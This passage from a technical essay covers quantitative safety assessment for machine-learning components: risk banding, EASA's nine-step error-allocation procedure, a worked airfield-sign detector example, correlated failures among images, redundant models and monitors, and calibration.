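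To find hazards, assessors work through four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the areas of life it can affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They then trace the steps from that aspect to the harm, estimate the bands using reference tables, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

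The assessment covers both the harm a model can cause by failing at a task and the harm it can cause by succeeding. A model that writes convincing scam emails for a criminal has done what its user asked, so an FMEA that lists only failures could omit the resulting harm.

Bands widen quickly when an estimate has several steps. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends a million emails a year, and assessors give these invented ranges:

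| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong recipient | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The mail filter fails to stop the email | 1 in 10 | Always |
| The email contains confidential details | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Each estimate assumes that the steps above it have happened. The first three ranges each span a factor of ten, but the result spans a factor of 1,000, from one leak in ten years to 100 a year. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and accept imprecision to cover more hazards.

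Jackson and colleagues describe a more detailed numerical method developed by the research organisation SaferAI. Its developers choose a scenario, such as one kind of attacker using one technique against one target. They estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage it does, first without AI and then with it. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to $30 million.

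Historical data provide the starting values. Experts then use benchmark scores to estimate how much AI changes each one. SaferAI represents uncertain probabilities with Beta distributions, which are curves over the values from 0 to 1. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each curve and calculates the damage, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of possible results.

The published application covers cyberattacks, so it estimates the effects of misuse. The same structure would work for an agent's failures, with the number of tasks in place of the number of attacks and the agent's errors in place of successful break-ins.

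The simulation can underestimate risk if it treats related quantities as independent. Suppose two safeguards each have an estimated 10% chance of failing, with the uncertainty in each estimate described by a Beta(2, 18) distribution. If the two estimates are independent, the average chance that both fail is 1%. If the two chances are always equal because the same factors determine both, the average rises to 1.4%. A model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that could be related in this way. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, rarely with good reason.

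SaferAI has also experimented with using language models to simulate experts. The models are much cheaper than people and can answer thousands of questions. But ten simulated experts that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different experience.

### A rough number or none

Supporters of rough estimates argue that people have to make decisions about AI systems anyway. Jackson and colleagues say that numbers let people compare risks, judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and set limits that regulators can enforce. A rule against "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon is hard to apply consistently if nobody has defined how much uplift is meaningful. Building a risk model also exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence, even before anyone adds numbers.

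One argument against numerical estimates is that they cover only the failures on the analyst's list, which is certain to be incomplete for a general-purpose system. Readers may also mistake a figure such as "3.2 leaks a year" for a measurement, especially once someone has copied it into a summary without its range. A team that writes "unknown" may be more likely to add a safeguard or run a test than one that has a reassuring but unfounded number.

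How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. The hospital's estimate of 0.1 to 100 leaks a year is too wide to show whether the agent meets a limit of one leak a year, so someone would have to narrow it, perhaps by checking a sample of emails. But suppose each leak costs the hospital $100,000, and an extra check on recipients would prevent 90% of leaks for $5,000 a year. Even at 0.1 leaks a year, the check would prevent an average of $9,000 in losses a year, more than its cost. So if the hospital trusts the range, it can buy the check without a more precise estimate.

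## From a system safety target to an allowed model error rate

A limit such as one leak a year applies to a whole system, including its hardware, filters and users. The model's developers need a more specific number, such as the share of images the model may get wrong. Engineers can find it by dividing the highest acceptable probability of the hazard among the parts of the system, then converting the model's share into a permitted error rate.

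### Dividing the target

In this example, which uses invented figures, a camera watches a level crossing and warns approaching trains if a vehicle is stuck on the tracks. The hazard is a blocked crossing with no warning, and the safety target is 1 in 100,000 per hour. Any one of the causes below can produce the hazard (an OR gate), so the rates allotted to them must not add up to more than the target.

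| Why a blocked crossing gets no warning | Share of the target, per hour |
|---|---|
| The camera or computer is out of order | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The radio link to the train is down | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The power supply has failed | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The learned component misses the vehicle | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 10⁻⁵ |

The component's permitted failure probability per demand is

share of the target ÷ (demands per hour × chance that nothing else catches the failure)

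If a vehicle gets stuck once every 500 hours, there are 0.002 demands per hour. With no other protection, the component can be allowed to miss at most 1 stuck vehicle in 400. If a sensor in the road independently catches 9 in 10 of the vehicles the component misses, the limit rises to 1 in 40.

The arithmetic doesn't determine the shares. It makes sense to give small shares to parts that can easily meet them, which leaves more for the learned component. A team could also start from the miss rate its model already achieves and work out what remains for the hardware, provided the hardware can meet it.

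In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed an early way to include a model's errors in this kind of calculation. They would use an upper bound on the model's true error, which is more cautious than using the error measured in a test. If the bound was too high, developers would add training data and try again. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that the available bounds for deep neural networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. For example, a guarantee that a model misses no more than 60% of vehicles could be correct but useless at this crossing.

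### EASA's nine steps

EASA set out a more detailed procedure in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. It offers the procedure as one possible approach, so applicants may propose another. Here are the nine steps, applied to the level crossing:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it. Here the input is a camera image and the output is "blocked" or "clear".
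2. List the component's failure modes. They include a missed vehicle and a false warning.
3. Choose metrics for the model, and set provisional thresholds that would meet the safety target.
4. Work out how each metric translates into the probability of a failure mode. For missed vehicles, the useful metric is the share of blocked-crossing images that the model labels "clear".
5. Estimate how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its development data, and add a margin. If the model misses 1% of vehicles in development and the margin is one percentage point, the later steps use 2%.
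6. Recalculate the failure probabilities with the margins included.
7. Work out how the processing after the model changes these probabilities, for example if the system combines several images before deciding.
8. Find out where the model's errors are unusually high, and look for remedies. If it misses most vehicles at night, the railway could light the crossing.
9. Write the safety requirements that follow, such as a maximum miss rate and a minimum light level.

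Step 3 goes from the target down to the model, and steps 4 to 7 go from the model's measured performance back up to the failure probability. If the margin in step 5 is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design.

EASA also warns that these error figures are averages. If 4% of stuck vehicles are on the crossing at night, and the model misses a quarter of those but none by day, it misses 1% of all stuck vehicles. A railway that used the 1% figure for a crossing with mostly night traffic would badly underestimate the risk. Only step 8 involves looking for such differences.

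According to a footnote in the same chapter, which refers readers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, "relating the notion of probability in AI/ML with safety analyses is challenging" and needs further investigation. The nine steps are therefore a plan for relating the two, and most of the difficulty is in step 4, where an error rate is converted into a failure probability.

EASA will not initially accept learned components with parts at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, or at the equivalent levels for air traffic systems, because experience is limited and some of the harder objectives still lack an agreed means of compliance. In ordinary aircraft design, a manufacturer can sometimes develop a part to a lower level because an independent part backs it up. EASA, however, forbids lowering the level of any part inside a learned component. Otherwise, an applicant could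 use a backup to lower a level B component to level C.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the concept paper to more techniques and uses. EASA's announcement mentions no change to the nine steps, and neither does the paper EASA prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how their test evidence connects to the safety assessment, which is the connection the steps are meant to establish. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a proposal that would let an AI system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall, but never where its failure would be catastrophic. Development could then be less rigorous, but the permitted error rate would still have to come from the safety target.

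### The emergency braking example

Pai's analysis of the airfield-sign detector covers the whole calculation, from a hazard to a neural network. The top event in the fault tree is a malfunction of the alert that warns pilots about a restricted area. Its possible causes are faults in the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and wrong output from the learned component. The earlier case study by Dmitriev and colleagues classified a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai classified it as a malfunction because an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

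The hazard is minor, so its limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai kept the earlier study's allowance of 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights for the learned component, which is a tenth of the hazard limit when averaged over a four-hour flight. Each flight involves two signs, so the component may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but it is a limit per sign because the calculation divides by the number of signs.

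The component gets 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the neural network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = sum for k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12−k)

Here k is the number of images in which the network misses the sign, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose those k images from the 12. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images, so for p = 0.1 the first term is

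792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

The terms for 8 or more misses add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. In total, the component misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. At p = 0.124 it misses about 2 in 10,000, which just meets the target.

Pai turned these results into two requirements for the network. It may miss the sign in at most 10% of the test images that contain one, and its true miss rate in use may be at most 12.4%. The gap between the two limits allows for a test miss rate that is lower than the true one. A narrower gap would require more independent test images.

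Pai's limit on the proportion of missed images per sign is harder to justify than the other requirements. The limit is 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, all divided by 12, so it allows two misses per sign but not three. Under the binomial formula, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images for about one sign in nine, although the component still confirms a sign after six misses. The limit might be useful as a warning level during tests, but applied to every sign it would reject a network that meets all the other requirements.

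### Why such a modest network seems good enough

The calculation turns the network's unimpressive miss rate of 1 in 10 images into a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 for the whole component. This improvement by a factor of 2,000 comes entirely from treating the 12 images as 12 separate chances to see the sign.

The images are very similar. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots takes all 12 in about 1.2 seconds, moving 1.6 metres between one image and the next. Snow on the sign or sun in the lens in one image will still be there in the next. If the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, the component would miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. Its real performance should lie between these extremes.

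The formula becomes even less believable with a better network. With a miss rate of 1 image in 50, it predicts fewer than one missed sign in a billion. This would satisfy a limit of 10⁻⁹ per sign, the same number aviation uses for catastrophic failures. But a single sign covered in mud for a week could produce more misses than the formula predicts for the life of the fleet.

A target ten times as strict, 2 signs in 100,000, lowers the network's permitted miss rate only from 0.124 to 0.087. That small improvement is enough if the images are independent, but if they aren't, the developers could make it and wrongly conclude that the component had become ten times safer.

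### Can a false assumption set a requirement?

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the formula on two grounds. First, the formula serves only to set the requirements. Developers may not use it to verify that the finished component meets them, and have to test with realistic sequences of images instead. Second, Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" because they are derived from it mathematically.

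The first argument is sound but incomplete. Pai's requirements include the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. If developers test complete approaches to signs and count the signs the component misses, a false assumption about individual images can't affect the result.

The second argument fails, because it needs the independence that the images lack. Here are three imaginary networks, each tested on 12 images of each of 100 signs:

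| Network | Images missed | Where the misses fall | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | One or two images of every sign | 0 |
| B | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | All 12 images of five signs | 5 |
| C | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | The six most distant images of every sign | 0 |

Network B misses half as many images as the requirement allows, but the component still misses 5% of the signs, 250 times the target. Network C misses far more images than the requirement allows, yet the component confirms every sign. A limit on the miss rate per image is therefore neither enough to meet the safety target nor always necessary.

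Pai also argues that requirements based on random errors describe the worst tolerable case, because random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure. But Network B also lies between those extremes, and it is far worse for safety than a network whose misses are random.

The 10% figure is still useful during development, because a network that misses 40% of images at all distances is unlikely to be good enough. But safety depends entirely on the test of complete approaches, which needs many thousands of signs to support a limit of 2 in 10,000. Developers therefore still have to verify the rare event, which the calculation seemed to let them avoid by replacing it with a common one that is easy to measure.

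### The earlier answer

Dmitriev and colleagues had reached a more lenient requirement for the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and needed only 5 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the number of events when there are very many opportunities, each with a small chance. Twelve images, each with a 19% chance of a miss, don't fit that description well, and Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise.

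Putting their values into the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit. With 5 detections needed, the highest miss rate that meets the target is about 0.173. Pai reads a slightly higher value, 0.177, from a graph. The correction is worth making, but the choice of distribution affects the result much less than the assumption of independence, which both calculations make.

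### What the example leaves out

Every numerical limit in the example concerns missed signs, so a network that reported a no-entry sign in every image would meet them all. Pai excludes false alarms by assuming that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that this assumption makes the requirements too optimistic.

There are far more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, because an aircraft passes only a couple of no-entry signs per flight but its camera films the airfield the whole time it taxis. In ten minutes, the camera records about 490 separate groups of 12 images. The last column below assumes that the network wrongly detects a sign in one image out of ten, and that these errors are again independent.

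| Detections needed | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | False alerts per ten-minute taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.173 | 2.1 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 0.27 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.02 |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 would let the developers use a weaker network, but pilots would get about eight times as many false alerts. Crews who hear two false alerts on every taxi would probably start to ignore all alerts, including the rare correct ones.

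The allowed 2 in 10,000 would also have to cover false alarms, because Pai's fault tree puts misses and false alarms under the same event. If each got half, the permitted miss rate per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111.

Misclassification is missing because the network has only one kind of sign to find. A detector that recognises many kinds could detect a no-entry sign but classify it as a harmless direction sign. Each image would then have at least three possible outcomes: the right sign, the wrong sign or no sign. Pai suggests extending the binomial formula to a multinomial one, which handles any number of outcomes.

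The example also assumes a working, well-mounted camera and undistorted images, so it doesn't cover robustness, meaning how well the network copes with abnormal inputs. Pai proposes treating these failures as part of the same total:

permitted miss rate = misses on abnormal images + misses on normal images

If water droplets blur 2% of the images and the network misses the sign in 60% of those, these misses account for 0.012 of the permitted 0.124. Robustness failures and ordinary errors therefore count toward the same limit, which is sensible because the crew gets no alert in either case. Counting them together requires an estimate of how often droplets, glare and camera faults occur.

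### Which errors should count

A typical benchmark counts every wrong answer equally, so a model that summarises patient records might lose as many points for a misspelled street name as for a missing allergy. A safety calculation needs to count only the errors that could contribute to the hazard. EASA suggests defining the model's error with quantities that match the hazard, and Pai separates safety-related requirements, which trace back to a hazard, from other requirements.

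At the airfield, whether a missed image matters depends partly on the aircraft's speed. At 30 knots, the aircraft needs about 66 of the 85 metres for the pilot to react and brake, so the system can miss only a few images. At 10 knots, it needs only about 18 metres. The camera would take roughly 130 images before the aircraft got that close, and the network could miss most of them without delaying the alert too long. A test that gave every image equal weight would mostly measure errors that don't affect safety.

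Some errors deserve extra weight. The alert matters only when the crew has overlooked the sign, which is more likely in fog. Suppose crews overlook 1 sign in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in fog. If the system misses 100 signs in clear weather, the crew will also overlook an average of 0.1 of them. If it misses 10 signs in fog, the average is 0.5. The 10 misses in fog are therefore five times as dangerous in total as the 100 in clear weather. Removing half of the clear-weather misses would reduce the system's total misses by about 45%, but would reduce the expected number of signs missed by both the system and the crew by only about 8%.

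A definition can also be stricter than the hazard requires. Pai counts a detection as correct only if the network draws an accurate box around the sign. But if the alert depends only on whether a sign is present, a badly drawn box does no harm. Counting it as a miss makes the measured miss rate too high, and could lead developers to spend time improving the boxes instead of the detection of signs in fog.

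The usual metric for a model that estimates a quantity is the average size of its errors, but a model with a small average error can still make dangerous ones. Take two models that estimate an aircraft's distance from an obstacle, where any error above 5 metres is dangerous. One is always wrong by 1 metre. The other is wrong by 0.5 metres in 99% of cases and by 50.5 metres in the other 1%. Both have an average error of 1 metre, but only the second makes dangerous errors.

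*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes a metric that shows this difference. The "Exceedance Rate" is the share of outputs that go beyond a set threshold. With a threshold of 5 metres, it is zero for the first model and 1% for the second. Dalla Corte applies the metric to a runway alignment system for helicopters, as part of a process designed to satisfy EASA's guidance. Converting the rate into a probability of failure per flight hour is left for future work.

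That step is difficult for the same reason as the calculation for the airfield signs. If a model produces ten estimates a second and the error exceeds the threshold in 1 of every 1,000, it makes 36 such errors an hour on average. If the errors are isolated, the software that smooths the estimates may remove every one. If all 36 come in a row, the aircraft follows dangerously wrong estimates for 3.6 seconds.

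## Errors that occur together in successive inputs, redundant models and monitors

When a model makes errors on several inputs in a row, the errors usually have a common cause, such as sun in the lens. The same cause can also produce errors in a second model or in the monitor meant to catch the first model's mistakes. Multiplying failure probabilities works for hardware that fails for unrelated reasons. Because learned components often fail for related reasons, multiplying their error rates can underestimate the probability that they fail together by a factor of thousands.

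### Glare at the airfield

Pai's airfield example requires 6 detections in 12 images. If the images were independent, a network that misses 1 image in 10 would miss about 5 signs in 100,000, which is below the limit of 20.

Now suppose aircraft meet 1% of the signs in glare, where the network misses each image with probability 0.8. To keep the average at 0.1, its miss rate per image for all other signs must be about 0.093. The binomial formula can then apply to each group separately.

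| Condition | Share of signs | Miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign | Missed signs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 0.8 | 98% | 981 |
| No glare | 99% | 0.093 | 0.003% | 3 |
| All signs | 100% | 0.1 | about 1% | 984 |

The component now misses nearly 50 times as many signs as the limit allows, although a test on single images would show the same 10% miss rate as before. The 8% of missed images that are in glare cause almost all of the missed signs.

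In the glare example, the correlation between two images of the same sign is only about 0.055, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always succeed or fail together. Even a correlation this small makes the failure probability about 200 times higher than it would be if the images were independent.

Taking more images doesn't help. With 24 images and 12 required detections, the chance of missing a sign in glare rises from 98% to 99.9%, because averaging over more images removes random misses but not persistent ones. Eliminating all misses outside glare would let the system detect only 3 more signs in every 100,000. To meet the limit, the developers would have to reduce the miss rate in glare to about 1 image in 4.

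Clustering also affects the conversion from errors per image to failures per hour. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) estimated failure rates from published data. One source reported 99.16% accuracy for a pedestrian detector over 8,000 images covering 267 seconds. They treated the remaining 0.84% as the chance of one failure in the whole 267 seconds, which gives 0.114 failures per hour, or about one every nine hours.

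But if 0.84% of the images were wrong, there were 67 wrong images in less than five minutes. That is about 13 failures per hour if they all came in one burst, and about 900 if each was a separate failure. We can't tell from the accuracy figure where in this range the true rate lies, but 0.114 is far below even the low end.

### Why some demands are hard for every model

A second model helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical model of this problem for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a vote among them. They gave every demand x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program chosen at random from all those the teams might have written would fail on it. Then

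P(one program fails) = average of θ

P(both programs fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs will on average fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate.

Suppose two models each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, and all their failures fall within the same hardest 1% of demands. Each model then fails on 1 in 10 of those hard demands. Even if their failures there are independent, both models fail together on 1 in 100 of them, which is 1 in 10,000 of all demands. Multiplying the overall failure rates would give 1 in a million.

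Littlewood and Miller refined the theory in 1989 by allowing for different development methods, according to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is small if different demands are hard for each method. It can also be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

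This can make a different kind of sensor more valuable than a similar one that fails less often. Suppose the first model uses a camera and all its failures occur in glare. Adding a second camera model that fails half as often, but also only in glare, would reduce joint failures to 1 in 20,000. Adding a radar instead would reduce them to 1 in 200,000, even if the radar failed on 1 in 200 demands, ten times as often as the second camera model, provided it failed equally often with or without glare.

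### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all the versions on a million random test cases. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

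*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the main test, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while the expected number was 115 if the programs failed independently. Many shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially difficult.

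Voting still reduced failures, from 387 of the million cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 cases each, more than the average single program. Voting removed the failures caused by a fault only when no more than one program in the group had that fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the improvement expected from independent failures that voting achieves. For these average failure counts, it is about 66%. Even so, the average group failed on 131 cases, when it would have failed on less than one if the failures had been independent. A fault tree that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failures by a factor of several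 hundred.

### Shared errors between trained models

Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had wrong answers that matched more often, even between companies. Matching errors are particularly harmful in a vote because they can form a majority.

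Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong at the same time. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

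effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. Mistakes about physical objects might overlap more than these do, or less.

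For a fault tree, the analyst needs the probability that two models fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it in terms of the two error rates and the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second model.

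That conclusion doesn't carry over to components with low error rates. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.26, the formula's two terms are about equal, at 0.040 and 0.042. If both are wrong 1 time in 1,000, the terms are 0.000001 and 0.00026, so almost all joint failures come from the correlation. In the earlier example, where two models failed together on 1 in 10,000 demands, the correlation was only 0.1.

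EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* tells applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care to confirm the expected benefit, for instance by checking that the errors are uncorrelated. Without such a check, the only safe estimate of how often two models fail together is the lower of their error rates, since they can't both fail more often than the better one does. Adding a second model with an equal or higher error rate therefore doesn't lower the estimate.

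### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, by Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, relies heavily on multiplying probabilities. The hazard is that a driverless freight train's obstacle detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is on it, and the target rate for this hazard is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detector has three modules, each with two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

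| Part | Calculation | Chance of missing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Assumed from published error rates | 0.04 |
| One module | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The analysis assumes that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. Multiplying by 2/24 gives a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times better than the target. One module alone would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), which is more than 1,000 times too high. The other two modules make up the difference, provided these assumptions hold:

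| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The hardware of the two channels doesn't fail together | Separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies |
| At least one channel notices fog, snow or a sandstorm, and the train stops | The images would lack shapes or look like random noise |
| The two channels in a module miss obstacles independently | A proposed statistical test |
| The three modules miss obstacles independently | Different training and different software, with no test described |

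The proposed test compares the pixels that mattered most to each channel's answer on each test image, not the channels' misses. It uses a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This is weak evidence about failures. Two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object on dark ballast. The test could also reject a pair because both channels work well, since two good channels should both respond to the pixels that show the obstacle.

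Counting joint misses would be more direct. If two channels each miss 4% of 10,000 test obstacles and are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about 16 times. A count of 100 would show that they are not independent. A count near 16 would support independence, but only for that pair. To meet the target, all six channels may miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles, and a test with 10,000 obstacles is too small to establish that.

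Varying difficulty could easily break this limit. Suppose that all the misses occur among the hardest 10% of obstacles, where each channel misses 40%. Every channel still has an overall miss rate of 4%. Even if the channels are independent within the hard group, all six miss

0.1 × 0.4⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴

of all obstacles. The hazard rate is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure and 340 times the target. Light fog that lowers the contrast but leaves shapes visible might have this effect without triggering the weather check. The paper suggests radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as further improvements. By the reasoning of Littlewood and Miller, they would probably contribute more than another pair of cameras.

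### What a monitor leaves uncaught

A runtime monitor checks a component while it operates and triggers a safe response, such as braking, when something looks wrong. If the response always works, the remaining failure probability is

P(component fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the component has failed)

The second factor, the share of failures that the monitor misses, has to come from the component's actual failures. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor flags 95% of images that differ from the training data. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 5% gives 5 missed pedestrians in 100,000 that the monitor doesn't catch. But if only 40% of the misses occur in unusual images, and the monitor flags just 5% of the ordinary-looking images in which the others occur, it catches 41% of the misses, and 59 in 100,000 remain.

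*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) measured how often a monitor caught a pedestrian detector's failures. The detector was tested in 100 difficult runs in a driving simulator, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. It had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. It failed to do so in 31 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 images, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian the detector had been tracking had disappeared.

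The monitor therefore missed 2 of 31 failures, or 6.5%. With so few failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. The test was fairly easy because Yang and Wang defined failure by the same rule the monitor enforces. The monitor might do worse with a pedestrian who is in glare from the start, since the detector would have no earlier track to lose.

In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. Developers can apply it in a simulator, where they know what each object is. On the road, the monitor would need another source of information to detect the misclassification.

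### Confidence and calibration

The statue cases also show why a model's stated confidence is not its probability of being right. A classifier typically calculates a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two answers, the confidence in the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. A difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. If training had produced scores twice as large, the model would give the same answer with a confidence of 99.97%. Nothing in the formula compares either number with how often the model is right.

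To calibrate a model, developers collect answers it gave with similar confidence on data it hasn't trained on and count how many are right. If a model is 99% confident in 10,000 answers and 300 are wrong, it should have been 97% confident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one number, here about 1.3, chosen to match its stated confidence to the results as closely as possible. This doesn't change the model's answers, so the 300 errors remain.

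A calibrated figure is an average over the calibration data. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 answers came from clear weather and included 190 errors, while the other 500 came from fog and included 110. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate is 2% in clear weather and 22% in fog. Multiplying the stated 3% by itself for several images of the same foggy scene would repeat the mistake of the airfield calculation.

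Object detectors give confidence values only for the objects they report. A pedestrian the detector misses may not appear in the output, in which case no low confidence value warns the rest of the system.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Disagreement can reveal errors that the models don't share. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

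### Updating the estimate during operation

A monitor's warning can also feed into a probability that changes as the system operates. In an invented example, a car misreads 2% of traffic signs, and a monitor flags 90% of the misread signs and 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the car has misread a flagged sign is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

Without a flag, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many related facts.

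*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a network for a simulated line of automated vehicles following a human driver. Its warnings come from SafeML, a method that checks whether new inputs resemble the training data. After the model reads a sign, SafeML compares the image's red, green and blue values with those in training images of the sign the model reported. It measures how far one set of values would have to shift to match the other, then uses repeated random samples to estimate how unusual that distance is, giving a p-value for each colour. If any p-value is 0.01 or lower, SafeML marks the reading as unreliable.

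The Bayesian network combines this flag with the speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and sensor quality. It assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle should stop relying on the sign reader. In two cases where the vehicle was driving below the limit it had read, the probability of the critical state was 4% without a flag and 54% with one.

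The 54% depends on the probabilities that developers enter in the network, and it is not the chance of a collision. A p-value of 0.01 also doesn't mean that the reading is 99% likely to be wrong, because an unusually dark image can still show a readable sign. In two of the ten cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, SafeML flagged a correct reading. They acknowledge that it also sometimes misses wrong readings. For example, it could miss the error when a sticker turns a 3 into an 8 if the sticker hardly changes the image's overall colours.

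Repeated warnings, like repeated images, may not be independent evidence. In the invented example, an independent second warning would raise the probability of a misreading from 27% to 87%. But if the second warning comes from a nearly identical picture taken a tenth of a second later, it adds almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay close to 27%.

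## How much testing or service a small failure probability requires

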